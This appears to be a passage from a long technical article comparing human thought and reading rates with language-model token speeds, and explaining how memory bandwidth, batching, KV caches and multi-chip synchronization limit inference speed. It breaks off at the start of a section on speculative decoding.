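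The highest estimate is about 25 times the speed of narration. Korba (1990), in *The Rate of Inner Speech*, recorded tiny movements of the speech muscles while people silently solved verbal problems. The participants then reported the fragments of inner speech they had used and expanded them into full statements of how they had solved each problem. The full statements corresponded to more than 4,000 words per minute, or about 89 tokens per second.

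Korba's figure of 4,000 words per minute counts the words participants needed to explain their thoughts to somebody else, when they had only a few fragments in mind. Similarly, a driver who brakes for a child might need a minute to explain a decision that took half a second, but that doesn't mean the driver thought the whole explanation at 120 times the speed of speech. Read as a speed of thought, Korba's figure would make humans faster than many commercial language models, but a model's chain of thought might well expand in the same way if someone asked the model to spell out everything its tokens implied.

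Korba's result fits the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky's old idea that inner speech becomes abbreviated as children grow up, until it approaches "thinking in pure meanings". *Inner Speech* (Alderson-Day and Fernyhough, 2015) gives the example of the single word "interview", which can express a person's worry, hopes and need to prepare all at once. *The ConDialInt Model* (Grandchamp, Rapin and colleagues, 2019) describes a range from fully worded inner speech to a condensed form that keeps the meaning but drops the sounds and grammar. The evidence is mixed on how much faster the condensed form is. *Inner speech in the daily lives of people with aphasia* reports that some researchers have removed condensation from the model because they think experimenters can neither manipulate nor measure it.

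In Fernyhough's theory, inner speech is normally condensed and becomes fuller under stress or when a problem is hard. If that is right, a researcher working through a difficult proof may spend much of the time thinking at roughly speaking speed, with faster, condensed thinking in between.

### Thought without words

Nobody knows how much thinking happens in words. *What the neurocognitive study of inner language reveals about our inner space* reports Noam Chomsky's claim that nearly all use of language is internal and the neuroscientist Bernard Baars's claim that inner speech "goes on all the time". The psychologist Russell Hurlburt told Popular Science that almost everybody believes this about themselves, but that people are poor judges of their own inner experience. He also says there are no definitive data on how often inner speech occurs.

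People also seem to differ a great deal in how much inner speech they have. *Not Everybody Has an Inner Voice* (Nedergaard and Lupyan, 2024) compared 46 adults who reported little inner speech with 47 who reported a lot. The first group did worse on a test of verbal memory and had more trouble judging whether words rhymed. A commentary, *Are There Really People With No Inner Voice?*, accepts those results but disputes the conclusion that some people have no inner speech at all. Either way, people with very little inner speech still think, and a rate in words per minute would miss most of their thinking.

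Erdil compares operation counts rather than words. He puts the brain at 10^15 operations per second, enough to run a leading model of 2024 at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens per second. By this measure, people would think far faster than most language models.

The estimate depends on the model chosen for the comparison. DeepSeek's V4-Pro uses about 98 billion operations per token, which would make the same brain equivalent to about 10,000 tokens per second. The smaller V4-Flash uses 26 billion, which would raise the figure to 38,000, even though the person thinks no faster. The estimate also includes everything the brain does in parallel, such as processing signals from the eyes, which Zheng and Meister put at over a billion bits per second for each eye. A single chain of thought might use only a small part of the brain's total computation.

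The table below shows how the choice of human measure affects the result for a model that writes 50 tokens per second. It includes the 380 words per minute that Epoch AI assumes for human thought, which is 60% above Brysbaert's reading rate.

| Human measure | Human tokens per second | Model's speed relative to the human |
|---|---|---|
| Finished prose, 1,000 words a day | 0.046 | 1,080 times |
| Average typing | 1.1 | 44 times |
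| Narration | 3.6 | 14 times |
| Silent reading | 5.3 | 9 times |
| Thought at 380 words per minute | 8.4 | 6 times |
| Korba's expanded inner speech | 89 | 0.6 times |
| Brain arithmetic, 2024 model | 1,000 to 10,000 | 0.05 to 0.005 times |

The table's top and bottom rows differ by a factor of more than 200,000, although the model's speed is the same throughout.

### Working hours

An AI system that runs all the time works 168 hours a week, 4.2 times as long as a person with a 40-hour week. At Epoch AI's rate for human thought, the person produces 1.2 million tokens in that week, and a machine running at the same speed produces about 5 million. If the person takes four weeks of holiday a year, the ratio rises to about 4.6.

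This gain applies to calendar time and only on long tasks. An 80-hour job takes a person two working weeks, while a machine of equal speed running nonstop finishes it in three days and eight hours. A one-hour job takes both of them an hour. The full factor also doesn't apply when the work consists of waiting, because a human researcher's experiments run overnight too. People may also keep thinking about a problem outside working hours, such as in the shower, which would make the true factor smaller.

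This advantage is easy to count twice. The rate of 0.046 tokens per second for finished prose assumes an eight-hour day. Spreading 1,000 words over all 24 hours instead lowers the rate to 0.015, which already accounts for nights, so multiplying by 4.2 afterwards would be wrong.

### An hour of silence and one line

Suppose a mathematician thinks silently for an hour and then writes one 20-token line, the key step of a proof. Measured by output, the mathematician worked at 0.0056 tokens per second, and a model writing 50 tokens per second is 9,000 times faster. If thought runs at 380 words per minute, the hour contained about 30,000 tokens, and the model is six times faster. By Erdil's conversion, the hour was worth between 3.6 million and 36 million tokens, and the model is much slower.

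Measuring in bits per second works no better here. The line carries about 80 bits, or 0.02 bits per second over the hour, a tiny fraction of the rate Zheng and Meister found for typists and gamers. The mathematician's brain did not slow down during that hour, but most of the work went into ideas that failed, and a measure based on the outcome doesn't count those.

A reasoning model can also work for minutes without visible output. If it spends 400 seconds on hidden tokens before writing the same line, its visible output is only 0.05 tokens per second. That is nine times the mathematician's 0.0056, because the mathematician took an hour to produce the line. The ratio of 9,000 came from comparing the model's rate of hidden reasoning with the mathematician's rate of written output.

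For the parts of the hour a researcher spends reasoning in sentences, a sensible rate is between the pace of speech and Epoch AI's 380 words per minute, or roughly 3.5 to 8.5 tokens per second. We can't reliably count tokens for the rest, such as picturing a surface or sensing that an approach won't work, so the only fair comparison there is how long the researcher and the AI each take to reach the line.

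## Why reading the model from memory sets the time per token

When one chip runs a language model for one user, it spends nearly all its time reading the model's parameters from memory rather than doing arithmetic with them. Anyone can calculate the resulting limit on the token rate from published figures for the model's size in bytes and the chip's memory bandwidth, which is how many bytes it can read per second.

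### One chip and one user

To produce a token, a chip has to fetch every active parameter from its main memory and use it in a multiplication. It has to fetch them all again for the next token because, as *LLM inference speed of light* (2024) explains, the fast caches next to the arithmetic units hold only tens of megabytes, while a model takes up many gigabytes.

Each parameter takes part in only two operations per token. Nvidia's H100 can do about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, but it reads only about 3.35 × 10^12 bytes per second from memory. In the time the H100 takes to read one 16-bit parameter, it could do about 600 operations.

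Erdil puts the two limits into one formula:

*time per token = the larger of (p × N ÷ B) and (2 × N × b ÷ C)*

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *p* the bytes per parameter, *B* the memory bandwidth, *b* the batch size and *C* the chip's operations per second. The first term is the time to read the parameters, and the second is the time to do the arithmetic. Erdil takes the larger of the two rather than their sum because a chip can read the next parameters while it works on the previous ones. The formula applies to short texts and to dense models, which use all their parameters for every token.

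A model with 70 billion parameters stored at one byte each takes up 70 gigabytes. An H100 chip reads 3.3 terabytes per second from memory, so reading the whole model for each token takes about 21 milliseconds, which allows 47 tokens per second. Each token also requires 140 billion arithmetic operations, which the chip can do in 0.07 milliseconds at 8-bit precision. Its arithmetic units therefore sit idle more than 99% of the time, and making them ten times faster without changing the memory would not speed up token generation.

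The limit of 47 tokens per second is between five and six times the rate that Epoch AI assumes for human thought. Real chips fall somewhat short of their advertised bandwidth. Erdil assumes they sustain 75% of it, which would lower the limit to 35 tokens per second.

### Sharing one read among many users

A chip that has fetched a parameter can use it for many requests before fetching the next one. The reading time stays the same however many requests share the pass, while the arithmetic grows with each one. Setting the two terms of Erdil's formula equal gives the critical batch size, at which reading and arithmetic take equally long:

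*critical batch size = p × C ÷ (2 × B)*

*All About Rooflines*, part of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* written at Google DeepMind, calculates a critical batch size of 298 for an H100 at 16 bits. The number of parameters cancels, so the result is the same for dense models of any size. Using 8 bits for both parameter storage and arithmetic leaves it roughly unchanged, because *p* halves and *C* doubles. Using 8 bits only for storage halves it.

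Batching greatly reduces the cost per token. Erdil assumes that an H100 rents for two dollars an hour. Serving one user at 47 tokens per second, it would produce about 170,000 tokens an hour, at a cost of $12 per million. If 300 users shared each read, the cost would fall to about four cents per million, and each user would still get 47 tokens per second. Beyond 300 users, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck, so every user's output slows down and the cost per token stops falling.

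According to this formula, an operator who cut the batch from 300 to one would pay 300 times as much per token and gain no speed. Real servers do speed up when they have fewer users, as Huang's did, because some work that the formula leaves out grows with the batch. With more users, the chips must read more KV caches, read more experts if the model is a mixture of experts, and exchange more data if they share the model. A smaller batch reduces this work, but each token costs more because fewer users share each read of the parameters.

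*Write-up of Reiner Pope's Lecture* (Solmaz, 2026) summarizes a rule of thumb for typical speeds from Pope, the head of the chip company MatX. An operator who wants to use the hardware well fills its memory with parameters and KV caches and reads everything once per forward pass. The time per pass is then the memory's capacity divided by its bandwidth. For an H100 with 80 gigabytes, this is 24 milliseconds, or 41 tokens per second. Nvidia's Rubin generation has 288 gigabytes and reads 20 terabytes per second, so a pass takes about 15 milliseconds. Pope said the figure has stayed near 20 milliseconds over many generations of memory. This helps explain why speeds around 50 tokens per second have been so common. Capacity grew almost as fast as bandwidth, so operators who filled the extra capacity could serve larger models or more users but gained little speed.

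Long prompts from new users create another conflict between speed and throughput. Servers often split such a prompt into chunks and generate tokens for existing users in between, so that nobody's output stalls. But the server has to read the parameters again for each chunk. Lian, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the resulting loss of throughput in *Human-Less LLM Serving*, using eight Nvidia H20 chips running a 32-billion-parameter model. Compared with no splitting, chunks of 512 tokens reduced total output by 15% when contexts were about 8,000 tokens long, and by 60% when they were about 64,000. These figures are for the worst case, in which agents that never paused kept the server constantly busy. With chunks of 8,192 tokens and pauses like those of human users, the loss was 1.9%.

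### Lower precision and mixture of experts

The most direct way to raise the limit is to store each parameter in fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 shrinks the 70-billion-parameter model from 140 gigabytes to 35 and raises the limit from 24 tokens per second to 94. Using fewer bits means rounding the parameters, which can make a model worse, but *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) reports that one method stores them in three or four bits with minimal loss of accuracy.

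On a single chip, the gain from lower precision can be close to the theoretical one. *LLM inference speed of light* describes a program that ran the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral 7B on an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. It took 15.4 milliseconds per token at 16 bits and 7.8 at 8 bits, running at about 90% of the speed that the bandwidth allows in both cases. The gain is smaller on servers that divide a model among several chips, because lower precision does little to shorten the delays between chips. For such servers, Erdil's full model predicts 83 tokens per second at 16 bits, 99 at 8 bits and 122 at 4 bits.

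Mixture-of-experts models also reduce the amount of data read per token, at least for a single user. North Mini Code, a programming model from Cohere, has 30 billion parameters but uses only 3.3 billion for each token. Cohere's *Inside the megakernel serving engine for North Mini Code* (2026) calculates that an H100 has to read 6.6 gigabytes of parameters per token at 16 bits, plus about half a gigabyte of KV cache when the text is 8,000 tokens long. That limits the speed to about 470 tokens per second. A dense model of the same total size would be limited to 56.

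This advantage shrinks as more users share the pass, because their tokens go to different experts. Erdil estimates the share of experts that the chip has to read as

*1 − (1 − 1/s)^b*

where *s* is the total number of experts divided by the number each token uses. North Mini Code sends each token to 8 of 128 experts, so *s* is 16. One request needs 6% of the experts, eight requests together need about 40%, and 64 need 98%. The formula assumes that tokens pick experts at random. Cohere found that real requests often choose the same ones, which keeps the reading lower.

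With a large batch, the chip reads the whole model but uses only a small part of it to compute each token, so it needs more users to keep its arithmetic units busy. Pope's rule estimates the critical batch size by multiplying 300 by the ratio of total to active parameters. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 33 times as many parameters as it uses per token, so its critical batch size would be nearly 10,000 requests, and serving it cheaply would require many simultaneous users.

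### The growing KV cache

The chip also has to read the KV cache for every new token, and the cache grows with the text. Batching doesn't help here, because each user has a different text and so a different cache. When reading is the bottleneck, the time per token becomes

*time per token = (parameter bytes + b × cache bytes per request) ÷ B*

Patel and Singh calculate that the cache for Llama 3 70B, a dense model from Meta, takes up 1.3 gigabytes at about 4,000 tokens and 42.9 gigabytes at about 128,000. The table shows how cache size affects the limit for one user on a chip that reads 3.3 terabytes per second. It assumes that everything fits in the chip's memory, but some cases would not fit on an 80-gigabyte H100.

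| Parameter precision | Length of text, tokens | Gigabytes read per token | Limit, tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | Short | 140 | 24 |
| 8 bits | Short | 70 | 47 |
| 4 bits | Short | 35 | 94 |
| 8 bits | 128,000 | 113 | 29 |
| 4 bits | 128,000 | 78 | 42 |

The tokens a reasoning model generates as it thinks add to its cache, so each new token takes longer as the chain of thought grows. Lowering parameter precision also speeds up generation less on long texts, unless the operator compresses the cache too.

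The cache also limits batching. At 8 bits, the 70-billion-parameter model leaves only 10 gigabytes free on an H100, enough for the caches of about seven users with 4,000 tokens each. The batch of 300 in the cost calculation above would not fit. Erdil gives another example, Mistral Large 2, which has 123 billion parameters and needs 36 gigabytes of cache per request at 100,000 tokens. With seven such requests, the chips already read more cache than parameters. Adding users beyond that saves little, because each adds another 36 gigabytes to read.

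Developers have responded by designing models with smaller caches. In grouped-query attention, several of the model's attention units share one set of stored results. DeepSeek's latent attention stores a compressed version, which in DeepSeek-V3 takes about 60 kilobytes per token of text, compared with 360 for Mistral Large 2. The compressed version requires more arithmetic, which according to Erdil can become the bottleneck at contexts as short as 10,000 tokens.

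### How close real chips come to the limit

Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, tested the simple formula by running three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on four Nvidia chips, one request at a time. These are the results for one of the models, Qwen-2.5-7B, at 16 bits and with 2,048 tokens of text:

| Chip | Bandwidth, gigabytes per second | Predicted milliseconds per token | Measured milliseconds per token | Share of peak bandwidth |
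|---|---|---|---|---|
| L4 | 300 | 51.2 | 63.2 | 81% |
| L40S | 864 | 17.8 | 24.6 | 72% |
| A100 | 2,039 | 7.5 | 24.2 | 31% |
| H100 | 3,350 | 4.6 | 17.0 | 27% |

The H100 has 11 times the bandwidth of the L4 but was only 3.7 times as fast. The A100 has more than twice the bandwidth of the L40S but was barely faster.

Chen's explanation is launch overhead. A forward pass runs many small programs called kernels, each doing one job, such as a matrix multiplication. Qwen-2.5-7B needs roughly 280 per token, and the server's main processor has to launch each one. A launch takes about as long on a slow chip as on a fast one. Launches add little to the time per token on an L4, which spends most of its time reading from memory, but an H100 finishes each kernel so quickly that launches take up a large part of the total.

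To test this, Chen used CUDA Graphs, an Nvidia feature that records the sequence of launches and replays it in one go. Across ten sessions on the H100, this cut the average time per token from 14.83 to 11.78 milliseconds, a speed-up of 1.26 times. On the L4 the speed-up was only 1.03 times. Chen had decided in advance that a speed-up below about 1.15 times on the H100, or above that on the L4, would count against the explanation.

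Chen concludes that launch overhead limits the H100, but the experiment supports only part of that claim. Reading the model from memory should take 4.6 of the original 14.83 milliseconds, which leaves about ten unexplained. CUDA Graphs, which reduce launch overhead, removed three of those. A diagram in the study attributes 11 milliseconds to launches, which is hard to reconcile with this result. Even with CUDA Graphs, the H100 used only 39% of its memory bandwidth.

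Other work suggests that much of the remaining time goes into waiting between kernels. In *Look Ma, No Bubbles! Designing a Low-Latency Megakernel for Llama-1B*, Spector, Juravsky and colleagues (2025) explain that a kernel normally can't start until every part of the previous one has finished, and then has to wait for its first data to arrive. Cohere gives the example of a kernel with 200 pieces of work. The H100 has 132 processors, so it does 132 pieces at once, then leaves 64 processors idle while it does the other 68.

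Both teams merged the entire forward pass into a single kernel, so a processor can start its next piece of work, or begin reading the parameters for it, without waiting for all the others. On an H100 running a model with about a billion parameters, Spector and colleagues reached 78% of peak bandwidth, compared with at most 50% for two popular serving programs. Cohere raised North Mini Code from 185 to 292 tokens per second, or from 39% to 62% of the limit. A good part of the shortfall therefore comes from software rather than the memory itself.

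Chen's results on the L4 show that how much lower precision helps also depends on the software. Storing Qwen-2.5-7B's parameters at about 4 bits each instead of 16 should make it almost four times as fast, because the chip runs so close to its bandwidth limit. One common program cut the time per token only from 62.3 to 59.4 milliseconds, because it converted the parameters back to 16 bits before multiplying. Another, with code written for the L4's generation of chips, cut it to 17.4 milliseconds.

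To account for these delays, the formula needs another term:

*time per token = overhead + the larger of reading time and arithmetic time*

Erdil's full model includes a delay of about 4 microseconds for each kernel launch. Four successive multiplications in each of 80 layers would add 1.3 milliseconds to the 21 milliseconds it takes to read the 70-billion-parameter model from memory. That lowers the limit from 47 to 44 tokens per second, so the simple formula still gives a good estimate for large models on one chip.

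Reading time is a poor guide to the time per token when the reading is already quick. In Chen's test with CUDA Graphs, about 7.2 of the 11.78 milliseconds per token went to something other than reading at full speed. If that part stayed the same, doubling the H100's bandwidth would make token generation only 1.24 times as fast. Dividing a model among several chips has the same problem, because each chip has less to read but the overhead doesn't shrink.

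## Splitting one model across many chips

Operators run large models on many chips at once, partly because the models don't fit in one chip's memory and partly because several chips can read a model's weights faster than one. Each extra chip shortens the reading time, but the chips have to exchange results several times in every layer, and the exchanges take longer as the group grows. Beyond a certain number of chips, adding more increases the time it takes to generate each token.

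### Pipeline and tensor parallelism

In pipeline parallelism, each chip holds a few complete layers. Eight H100s could share the 80 layers of Llama 3 70B, with ten layers each. At 8 bits per parameter, each chip reads its 8.75 gigabytes of parameters in 2.7 milliseconds and passes the result to the next chip. Each token must pass through all eight chips in turn, which takes 21 milliseconds, the same as on a single chip. Total throughput still rises, because the other seven chips can work on other users' tokens. Erdil points out that eight separate copies of the model would raise throughput just as well with less communication. Pipeline parallelism is therefore mainly useful when a model is too big for the memory available.

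In tensor parallelism, every chip holds a slice of every layer. The same eight H100s would each read an eighth of the first layer at the same moment, then an eighth of the second, and so on. Reading the whole model then takes 2.7 milliseconds instead of 21. If there were no other delays, one user would get 377 tokens per second instead of 47.

The other delays come from combining the results from each slice. Each number in the result of a matrix multiplication is a sum, and a chip with only part of the matrix can often compute only part of that sum. The chips then add up their partial sums and send the totals back to every chip that needs them, an operation called an all-reduce. No chip can start the next step until the all-reduce has finished.

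How much data the chips have to exchange depends on how the operator cuts the matrices. Pope, Douglas and colleagues at Google compared two layouts in *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (2022). The simpler one cuts each matrix into strips. If the operator cuts the first of two successive matrices by its outputs and the second by its inputs, each chip already has the numbers it needs for the second multiplication, so the chips combine results only once per pair of matrices. But each chip sends and receives the same amount of data no matter how many chips there are, so communication eventually becomes the bottleneck as the operator adds chips.

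The second layout cuts each matrix in both directions. With 64 chips and a matrix of 1,024 by 4,096 numbers, each chip gets a square block of 256 by 256. The chips exchange results more often, but the exchanges are smaller, and the time they take falls with the square root of the number of chips. Pope and colleagues calculate that, for typical models, this layout is better with more than 16 chips.

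Those calculations concern the volume of data, which matters most when many users share a forward pass. With one user, the chips exchange very little data. A list of 8,192 numbers, the width of Llama 3 70B, takes up 16 kilobytes, and a link carrying 112 gigabytes per second can send it in 0.15 microseconds. But Erdil estimates that even a very short message between neighbouring chips takes about one microsecond to arrive, and an all-reduce involves several messages in a row.

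Mixture-of-experts models can be split with less communication between chips, because different chips hold different experts and the system sends each token only to the chips it needs. Once there are more chips than active experts, adding chips hardly increases the data exchanged per token. But the whole batch has to wait for the busiest expert. In a simulation of DeepSeek-V3 with 64 requests in a batch, *Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025) found that the busiest expert received three times as many tokens as the average one.

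### The best number of chips

In 2022 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt suggested that operators could keep speeding up a model by adding chips. He observed that a matrix multiplication can be cut along three dimensions, while each matrix has only two. Halving all three dimensions gives eight pieces, each with an eighth of the arithmetic but a quarter of the data. Eight times as many chips could therefore move the data four times as fast, at only twice the cost per token, and an operator could keep repeating the step. Erdil asked why companies did not serve models much faster if this was true, and concluded that the delay in each exchange between chips prevents speed from continuing to increase this way.

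Erdil assumes that the chips taking part in an all-reduce form a ring. The partial sums travel around it once to be added up, and the totals travel around it again. With the matrices cut in both directions, each ring contains about √*n* of the *n* chips, so an all-reduce takes 2 × (√*n* − 1) hops. Each of the four successive multiplications in a standard layer ends in an all-reduce. This gives

*time per token = 2 × S × (√n − 1) + M ÷ n*

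Here *S* is the product of the number of layers, the number of all-reduces per layer, and the delay per hop, and *M* is the time one chip would need to read the whole model. Adding chips increases the first term, the synchronization delay, and reduces the second, the reading time. The formula leaves out arithmetic, which at moderate batch sizes happens while the chips are reading.

The best number of chips is the one at which an extra chip adds as much synchronization delay as it saves in reading time. Setting the derivative of the formula to zero gives

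*S ÷ √n = M ÷ n²*, so *n = (M ÷ S)^(2/3)*

For Llama 3 70B on H100s, *S* is 80 layers × 4 all-reduces × 1 microsecond, or 0.32 milliseconds. At 16 bits the parameters take up 140 gigabytes, so *M* is about 42 milliseconds. Dividing *M* by *S* gives 133, and raising that to the power of two-thirds gives 26 chips. Synchronization then takes 2.6 milliseconds per token, and reading the parameters takes 1.6. Erdil puts the resulting speed at 234 tokens per second. The table shows the formula's results for other numbers of chips.

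| H100s | Synchronization, milliseconds | Reading, milliseconds | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (if the model fitted) | 0 | 42.4 | 24 |
| 8 | 1.2 | 5.3 | 154 |
| 26 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 234 |
| 64 | 4.5 | 0.7 | 194 |
| 256 | 9.6 | 0.2 | 102 |

Using 26 chips instead of one generates each token ten times as fast and, at the same batch size, makes it 2.6 times as expensive. Operators pay more than that for top speed because they must also reduce the batch size to limit the volume of data.

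Substituting the best number of chips into the formula gives the shortest possible time:

*minimum time per token = 3 × S^(2/3) × M^(1/3) − 2 × S*

For large models the last term is small, so the exponents imply that halving the delay per hop would cut the time per token by 37%, while doubling memory bandwidth would cut it by only 21%.

Measurements support the claim that bandwidth has a weaker effect. Pope and colleagues ran PaLM, a dense Google model with 540 billion parameters, on 64 of Google's TPU v4 chips. Storing the parameters in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the time needed to read them, as doubling the bandwidth would, but it reduced the time per token by only 23%, from 36.9 to 28.5 milliseconds. At full bandwidth, the 64 chips could read the 8-bit model in about 7 milliseconds, a quarter of the measured time per token.

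The formula pessimistically assumes that chips do nothing while waiting for each other's results. They could use that time to load parameters for the next step into their caches. Erdil calculates that 35 H100s together have enough cache to hold a whole layer of a 70-billion-parameter model.

Its optimistic assumptions matter more. In Erdil's fuller model, based on Nvidia's own software, each all-reduce takes 6.8 microseconds to start and each multiplication takes 4 microseconds to launch. Llama 3 70B needs 320 of each per token, so these fixed delays alone add up to 3.5 milliseconds and limit the speed to about 290 tokens per second. An all-reduce that spans several servers takes longer still. With 8-bit parameters, the simple formula gives a maximum of 308 tokens per second, while the fuller model gives 152 on 24 H100s. The fuller model gives 132 for the A100, so the H100's 64% higher bandwidth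 makes it only 15% faster.

### Why delay grows with the square root of model size

The same formula explains how speed depends on the size of a model. Reading time is proportional to the number of parameters, and synchronization delay is proportional to the number of layers. Developers usually make larger models both wider and deeper, and Erdil assumes that the number of layers grows with the fourth root of the number of parameters, *P*. The minimum time per token is then proportional to

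*(P^(1/4))^(2/3) × P^(1/3) = P^(1/6) × P^(1/3) = P^(1/2)*

A dense model with four times as many parameters should therefore take about twice as long per token if the operator can add chips, and four times as long on a single chip.

Pope and colleagues had already estimated roughly this square-root relationship from their measurements of three sizes of PaLM. Erdil gives their best times per token as 4 milliseconds for 8 billion parameters, 13 for 62 billion and 32 for 540 billion. Based on the smallest model's time, the rule predicts 11 milliseconds for the middle model and 33 for the largest. Pope and colleagues report 28.5 milliseconds for the largest, slightly faster than Erdil's figure. The rule also fits the fastest services on Nvidia chips in 2024. Given 400 tokens per second for Llama 3 8B, it predicts 135 for a model with 70 billion parameters and 56 for one with 405 billion. Erdil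 found both predictions consistent with what the leading providers offered.

This agreement is partly luck. Erdil acknowledges that the simple formula omits several effects that should slow large models further, and that they seem to cancel out. The rule's accuracy also depends on how many layers a model has for its size. Llama 3 70B has 2.5 times as many layers as Llama 3 8B, while the fourth-root assumption would give 1.7 times as many. The full formula therefore predicts that the 70B model will run at a quarter of the 8B model's speed instead of a third. Of two models with the same number of parameters, the one with fewer layers can run faster.

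### Nvidia's limit study

Erdil described what existing chips and software could do, while Davies and colleagues at Nvidia modeled the best that hardware could do in a July 2025 study. Their performance model, LIMINAL, adds synchronization delay to the longer of reading time and arithmetic time. It assumes that chips always have the next data ready and that software causes no delays. The standard chip in the study reads 4 terabytes per second and stores 96 gigabytes, and up to 128 of them share an AI model with 8-bit parameters. Each layer needs three synchronizations, which take 200 nanoseconds apiece in groups of fewer than 16 chips and 1.5 microseconds apiece in larger groups.

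These are the predicted speeds, in tokens per second, for a single user with a text of about 4,000 tokens:

| Model | 8 chips | 32 chips | 128 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 486 | 1,200 | 2,100 |
| Llama 3 405B | 86 | 290 | 776 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 52 | 196 | 661 |

Longer texts make little difference at this scale. With 128,000 tokens, the 405-billion-parameter model still reaches 743 tokens per second on 128 chips.

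For Llama 3 70B, Davies and colleagues predict a maximum about nine times Erdil's 234. They reach it with 128 chips, a number at which Erdil's formula predicts that the model would slow down. Most of the difference comes from how long they assume the chips take to synchronize. In Erdil's simple formula, an all-reduce among 26 chips takes about 8 microseconds and gets slower as the group grows, so the four in each layer take 33 microseconds. Davies and colleagues assume 4.5 microseconds per layer, whether there are 32 chips or 128. They base their delays on fast links that others had demonstrated in small networks.

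Karthikeyan Sankaralingam, one of the study's authors, gave higher figures in a later talk, *Serving Intelligence*. He concluded that well-tuned systems of 128 chips could reach 2,000 to 5,000 tokens per second for each user. His figures were 5,000 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, 3,800 for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, and 2,600 for Kimi K2, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters, all of which are mixture-of-experts models. The figure for DeepSeek-V3 rose to 2,400, probably because the original study assumed that every token required reading every expert, although each token uses only 8 of the 256, plus one that all tokens share. The figure for the dense Llama 3 405B stayed at 780.

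Operators would rarely want to run such a system at top speed. For Llama 3 70B with short texts, Davies and colleagues found that serving 32 users at 1,913 tokens per second each, instead of one user at 2,059, produced nearly 30 times as many tokens for the same power. At top speed, about three-quarters of the time per token goes to synchronization, which in their model takes no longer when more users share the pass. The extra users also add little data to read, since the parameters and caches take up 85 gigabytes for 32 users, compared with 66 for one. Filling the memory with users raises total output to 822,000 tokens per second, but each user gets only 42.

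### Predictions and real hardware

Davies and colleagues compared their model, LIMINAL, with a real H100 on one matrix multiplication from Llama 3 405B. LIMINAL predicted 146 microseconds, but the chip took 736. They attributed the gap to the time needed to launch the operation and the chip's failure to fetch data in advance. They also compared LIMINAL with a detailed simulation of a commercial chip. LIMINAL's speeds were 1.6 to 2.3 times those from the simulation.

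A revised version of the study, *LIMINAL* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025), reports a mean absolute error of 7.6% against existing hardware. That is much better, but it may not mean the forecasts are accurate. In *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* (2026), Sankaralingam reprints reviews of *LIMINAL* written by AI systems as a demonstration. According to these reviews, the study's estimates match the hardware this closely only when they include the delays of current systems, such as 10 microseconds for each all-reduce. The forecasts for 128 chips assume one microsecond.

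The AI reviewers also pointed out that the tests covered five models on one server with eight H100s and used texts of up to 8,000 tokens. The forecasts extend to 128 chips, texts of 128,000 tokens and models with a trillion parameters. This is a serious objection, because the forecasts depend largely on synchronization in large groups of chips, and the tests provide little evidence about that.

They also objected that the study's standard chip, based on Nvidia's Blackwell design, reads 4 terabytes per second, while the B200, a Blackwell product, reads 8. They suspected that this made future memory look better by comparison. The lower figure is defensible, since Davies and colleagues describe a chip made of a single piece of silicon and a B200 contains two. But it affects the study's conclusion that no system with the standard chip's type of memory could reach 1,000 tokens per second on the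 largest models with long texts. With 128 B200s, the study's own formula gives about 1,050 tokens per second for Llama 3 405B.

### The synchronization bound

Synchronization between chips limits speed even if reading from memory takes no time. Llama 3 405B has 126 layers with three synchronizations each, or 378 per token. If each synchronization takes 1.5 microseconds, they total 567 microseconds per token, which limits the model to about 1,760 tokens per second. If each takes 200 nanoseconds, they total 76 microseconds, and the limit rises to about 13,200 tokens per second. These limits are roughly 200 and 1,600 times the speed that Epoch AI assumes for human thought.

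The next table applies Davies and colleagues' formula to the same model on 128 chips, with a text of about 4,000 tokens. Thirty terabytes per second is their figure for an advanced future memory that stacks layers of storage.

| Delay per synchronization | 4 terabytes per second | 30 terabytes per second | Unlimited bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 microseconds | 220 | 260 | 265 |
| 1.5 microseconds | 776 | 1,510 | 1,760 |
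| 200 nanoseconds | 1,250 | 5,800 | 13,200 |

With today's synchronization delay of about 10 microseconds, memory seven and a half times as fast would make the model only 16% faster. With a delay of 1.5 microseconds it would nearly double the model's speed, and with 200 nanoseconds it would more than quadruple it. Davies and colleagues found the same pattern when they varied memory bandwidth and synchronization delay separately. The first doubling or quadrupling of bandwidth helped a lot, but further increases helped less because synchronization took up a growing share of the time. They also found that large groups of chips are worthwhile even when synchronization is slow. With current memory, 128 chips that took 10 microseconds to synchronize still beat eight that took 200 nanoseconds.

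It is uncertain whether 128 chips could ever synchronize in 200 nanoseconds, a time in which light travels only 60 metres. Davies and colleagues assumed this synchronization time for large groups only to isolate the effect of memory.

The limit depends on a model's depth, not its total size. DeepSeek-V3 has more parameters than Llama 3 405B but only 61 layers. At 1.5 microseconds per synchronization, its limit is about 3,640 tokens per second, not counting the time to send tokens to their experts.

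Davies and colleagues concluded that hardware alone would not take large models to 10,000 tokens per second. At that speed, each token takes 100 microseconds, so Llama 3 405B would have to complete each synchronization in 265 nanoseconds, even if reading from memory took no time. If each synchronization took 1.5 microseconds, a model could have at most 22 layers. They expected such speeds to require smaller models, shorter texts or algorithms that do more of the work in parallel. In a talk, Sankaralingam was more optimistic about hardware but said that reaching 50,000 to 100,000 tokens per second would require new algorithms. One such approach is to produce several tokens per forward pass, so that they share the time spent on synchronization. Four tokens per pass would raise the limit for Llama 3 405B from 1,760 to about 7,000 tokens per second.

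## Producing several tokens per forward pass

Memory and synchronization limit how many forward passes a model can run per second, but a model can write faster by producing several tokens per pass. The usual method is speculative decoding, in which a small, fast draft model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. This method often generates a single chain of text two to five times as fast, without lowering the quality of the large model's output.

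### Guessing and checking

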